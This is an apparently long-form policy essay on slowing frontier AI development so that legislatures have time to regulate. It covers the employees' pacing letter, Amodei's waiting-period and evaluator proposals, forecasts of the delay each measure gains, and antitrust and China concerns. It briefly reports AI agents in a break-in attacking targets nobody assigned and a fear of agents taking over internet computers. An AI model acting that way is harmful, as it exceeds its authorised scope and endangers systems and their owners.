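Suppose a legislature needs 12 months to agree on a law: four for reading, summarising and drafting, and eight for argument and persuasion. If AI makes the reading, summarising and drafting ten times faster, the total falls to 8.4 months. Even if that work took no time, the law would still take eight months. Under these assumptions, better tools would help a legislature that was slightly too slow, but not one that had only a few weeks to act.

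Individual learning may take up little of those eight months. Participants in deliberative polls often change their minds in a single weekend. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion spent five weekends on the subject, beginning in November 2016, but the referendum didn't take place until May 2018. In between, a parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, ministers prepared the referendum and campaigners made their case to the public. An assembly's members may be ready to decide long before everyone else, and people who took no part in its discussions have no obvious reason to accept its conclusions.

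AI could let many more citizens take part in such discussions at the same time, which would shorten the process without rushing anyone. Each person would still have to give up a weekend, which people with the least free time would be least likely to do. Organisers could also use the same systems to push participants towards a preferred conclusion. Enríquez and colleagues therefore do not want AI directly involved in formal decisions.

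Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose a different shortcut in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that ordinary records of people's preferences give little guidance in new situations because they contain no reasons. They want systems that record why people hold a value and can apply it to later cases, in a way that anyone can trace back to what people originally endorsed. An agency could use such a record to update a rule without guessing what the public would have wanted. The approach is still mostly theoretical, and people may disagree about what their earlier reasons imply.

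Assemblies and trigger rules could also work together. An assembly could spend several weekends in 2027 discussing what evidence would justify stopping a company from using its own model. Parliament could debate the assembly's answer for a year and write it into a trigger rule, and officials could apply the rule within a week in 2029. Voters would then know the terms before anyone used the power, and could vote to change them at an election if they disagreed.

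## Slowing AI development to give democracies time

Trigger rules and citizens' assemblies help only if they are ready before the dangerous systems are. Another option is to slow the technology down so that institutions can catch up. Marchant considered this highly unlikely in 2011, but by the summer of 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for the means to do it.

### The employees' letter

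On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier AI development.

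Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. They also did not say what evidence would justify a slowdown, how long it should last or who should decide. This helped people with different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, thought the wording far too soft. He asked how "oversight" would help against machines that can improve themselves.

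OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders. By one count on the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Sam Altman told a podcast that AI companies might have to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. Hardening suggests better defences, such as hospitals repairing their software, and much of this needs no new law. A delay long enough for defences, safety research or public debate may not be long enough for the others. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, made the case for debate most directly. He wanted companies to disclose more about training and internal deployment first, because the public can't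 decide democratically about things it doesn't know about.

### What Amodei proposed in September

In June Amodei mainly wanted legislatures to move faster, but by September he also wanted AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

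He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

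Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two depend on it, since a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

Amodei thinks a pause made "little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. AI can also do some of this work. Noahpinion describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in about the same time.

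The argument about 2023 concerns researchers and applies less well to legislators, who could have used a pause to hire technical staff or require incident reports. Neither step depends on having better models to study. But the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and Congress has since gone more than three years without passing a binding law on frontier models, so another six months seems unlikely to have made the difference.

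In his essay, Amodei treats time for public debate as a secondary benefit of slowing AI development. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slowing down would give more time for "the necessary public deliberations". He doesn't estimate how long those deliberations would take.

### The wait between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on these ideas. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and it would limit the automation of AI research and how fast frontier AI advances. He still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

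The most specific part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much stronger model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait substantially longer. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a legislature could enforce such a rule. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a new model could stop one that was already causing damage.

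Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

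### Why six weeks gains only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, put the delay into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so small because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks testing new methods on smaller models, with help from existing versions of Claude. They can then use what they discover when pretraining begins, so the new model should be better than the one they would have trained six weeks earlier. Two or three days is 5–7% of 42 days, so in the group's model the continuing research makes up for more than 90% of the delay.

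The delay is still useful if engineers spend the six weeks protecting model weights. But a delay can badly hurt a company in a close race and still give a legislature almost no extra time.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A fixed wait causes more delay as progress accelerates, since 60 days might then cover several generations of AI. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the later automation of nearly all office work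 by three and a half to five months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A larger delay would require companies to put fewer resources into research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an imaginary company that uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable. They would cap that share at 15%, let the company use the rest for customers or safety research, and have an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that starting this cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent disaster, so they want governments to use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

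### The time gained and the time a law takes

The table compares these estimates with the time it took to bring two real laws into force.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Share of SB 53's 12 months | Share of the EU AI Act's 39 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 10% | 3% |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 35% | 11% |
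| 15% cap on computing for capability research | About a year | 100% | 31% |

The figures refer to slightly different milestones, and all come from the AI Futures Project or its model. The group expects very rapid progress. If it is wrong, legislatures may have enough time without any slowdown.

Small gains in time can still matter to a legislature that is nearly fast enough. The hypothetical legislature described earlier needs 33 months. If the damage becomes permanent after 30 months, the four months gained from a 60-day wait would be enough. If it becomes permanent after 24 months, the legislature would need a longer delay, such as the extra year from a computing cap. Neither measure would give enough time to a legislature that needed five years.

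Congress could not write a law in two weeks, so a short wait is much more useful to officials who already have legal powers, such as those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A 14-day wait would give an evaluator more than a week for testing and still leave the Secretary of Commerce time to suspend the model before the company used it in its research.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is probably sincere but objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. Amodei cites the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for his evaluators. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the law makes them. He also argues that if the evaluators at Anthropic earn far less than its staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake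 in the company. He expects their relationship with Anthropic to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which partly answers the objection. Until the law requires them, Anthropic can end the arrangement, shorten the 14-day wait or resume training whenever it likes. Voters had no say in the six-week delay, but they also have no say when a company speeds up.

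Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation for their own benefit, Axios reported in December. In September he had told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask the government for anything in return. He preferred to rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

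Some on the left also distrust the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. *Scientific American* noted that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came just days after the company confidentially filed to go public.

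The suspicion is reasonable, because compulsory audits would cost Anthropic little extra if it already does them, while a smaller competitor would have to start from scratch. But some of the plan would put more legal pressure on Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. However, Anthropic's leaked October draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so legislators should judge the company by the text it lobbies for as well as by its chief executive's essays.

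Sacks's alternative would preserve people's right to compensation without creating a licensing office that companies could capture. But it does little about irreparable harm, and a court cannot make a company pay victims more than the company has. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

### Antitrust law

If the leading AI companies agreed to release better models more slowly, they might break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from jointly restricting what they sell. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may discourage even cooperation that would clearly make AI safer. A coordinated pause is the hardest case. Lawfare quotes a public statement in which Anthropic says it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

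AI companies whose leaders support a slowdown face legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. A slowdown could leave customers paying the same price for worse products, and a company could use safety as an excuse to stop competing.

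Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will apply the rule of reason to honest safety research. That would help companies share test results, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to hold back better products.

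A slowdown ordered by Congress would avoid most of this problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Antitrust law therefore pushes the decision towards elected representatives, where Karpf and many others think it belongs. But this makes the proposal partly circular, because Congress would have to pass a law to begin the slowdown that is meant to give it time to legislate. The most plausible solution would be a narrow law that only imposed a wait, because legislators could settle the harder questions once it was in force.

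### Competition with China

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep restricting exports of advanced technology to China while seeking an agreement on safety. He also welcomed the White House's move in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Other advocates of slowing down think the danger from China is exaggerated. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies benefit from American models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1–2%, starting from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. That estimate may be right for testing and reporting, but it would not hold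 for a rule that cut the share of a company's computing power used for research from 64% to 15%.

A country that slows down alone can do so only until its lead runs out, unless it is willing to fall behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's most ambitious plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

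A 60-day wait is probably short enough for the United States to adopt alone, but it gives Congress only a few months. A delay of several years would give Congress ample time, but it would probably need an agreement with China, and negotiating one could take longer than passing a law.

### Whether legislatures would use the time

The residents' board that reviewed DNA research in Cambridge used a delay well, but it had a specific question to answer, and Harvard was waiting for the result. Congress, by contrast, took years to act on what it already knew about the supersonic airliner.

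A successful slowdown might make Congress less likely to act, because its interest in AI has tended to rise after alarming events and slower progress should mean fewer of them. A one-year sunset clause would pressure members to take a position, although companies that wanted to move faster could try to block the vote.

California may provide the first test of slowing AI development. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research. Both rules would begin on 1 April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but think it might gain a year at best.

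They also think it may come too late and have found a large gap in it. Companies could avoid both rules by doing their research with models trained on less than 10²⁵ operations, and these models are improving quickly. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Independent checks of companies' figures would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Legislators can evidently draft a slowdown quickly, but most of the deliberation about how strict it should be hasn't happened yet.

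If a slowdown began in January 2027, observers could check that summer whether legislators' own staff had read the evaluators' unredacted reports, and whether the committees had published a draft and changed it in response to criticism. These checks would be a better way to judge whether the legislature was using the extra time than counting hearings. By the end of the year, the legislature should have voted on what would happen when the slowdown ended. A considered vote against regulation would count as using the time, unlike letting the deadline pass because nobody could agree.

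Sometimes the bill hardly needs to change because the time goes into persuading people. Much of the time between the British votes on embryo research in 1985 and 1990 was used this way.
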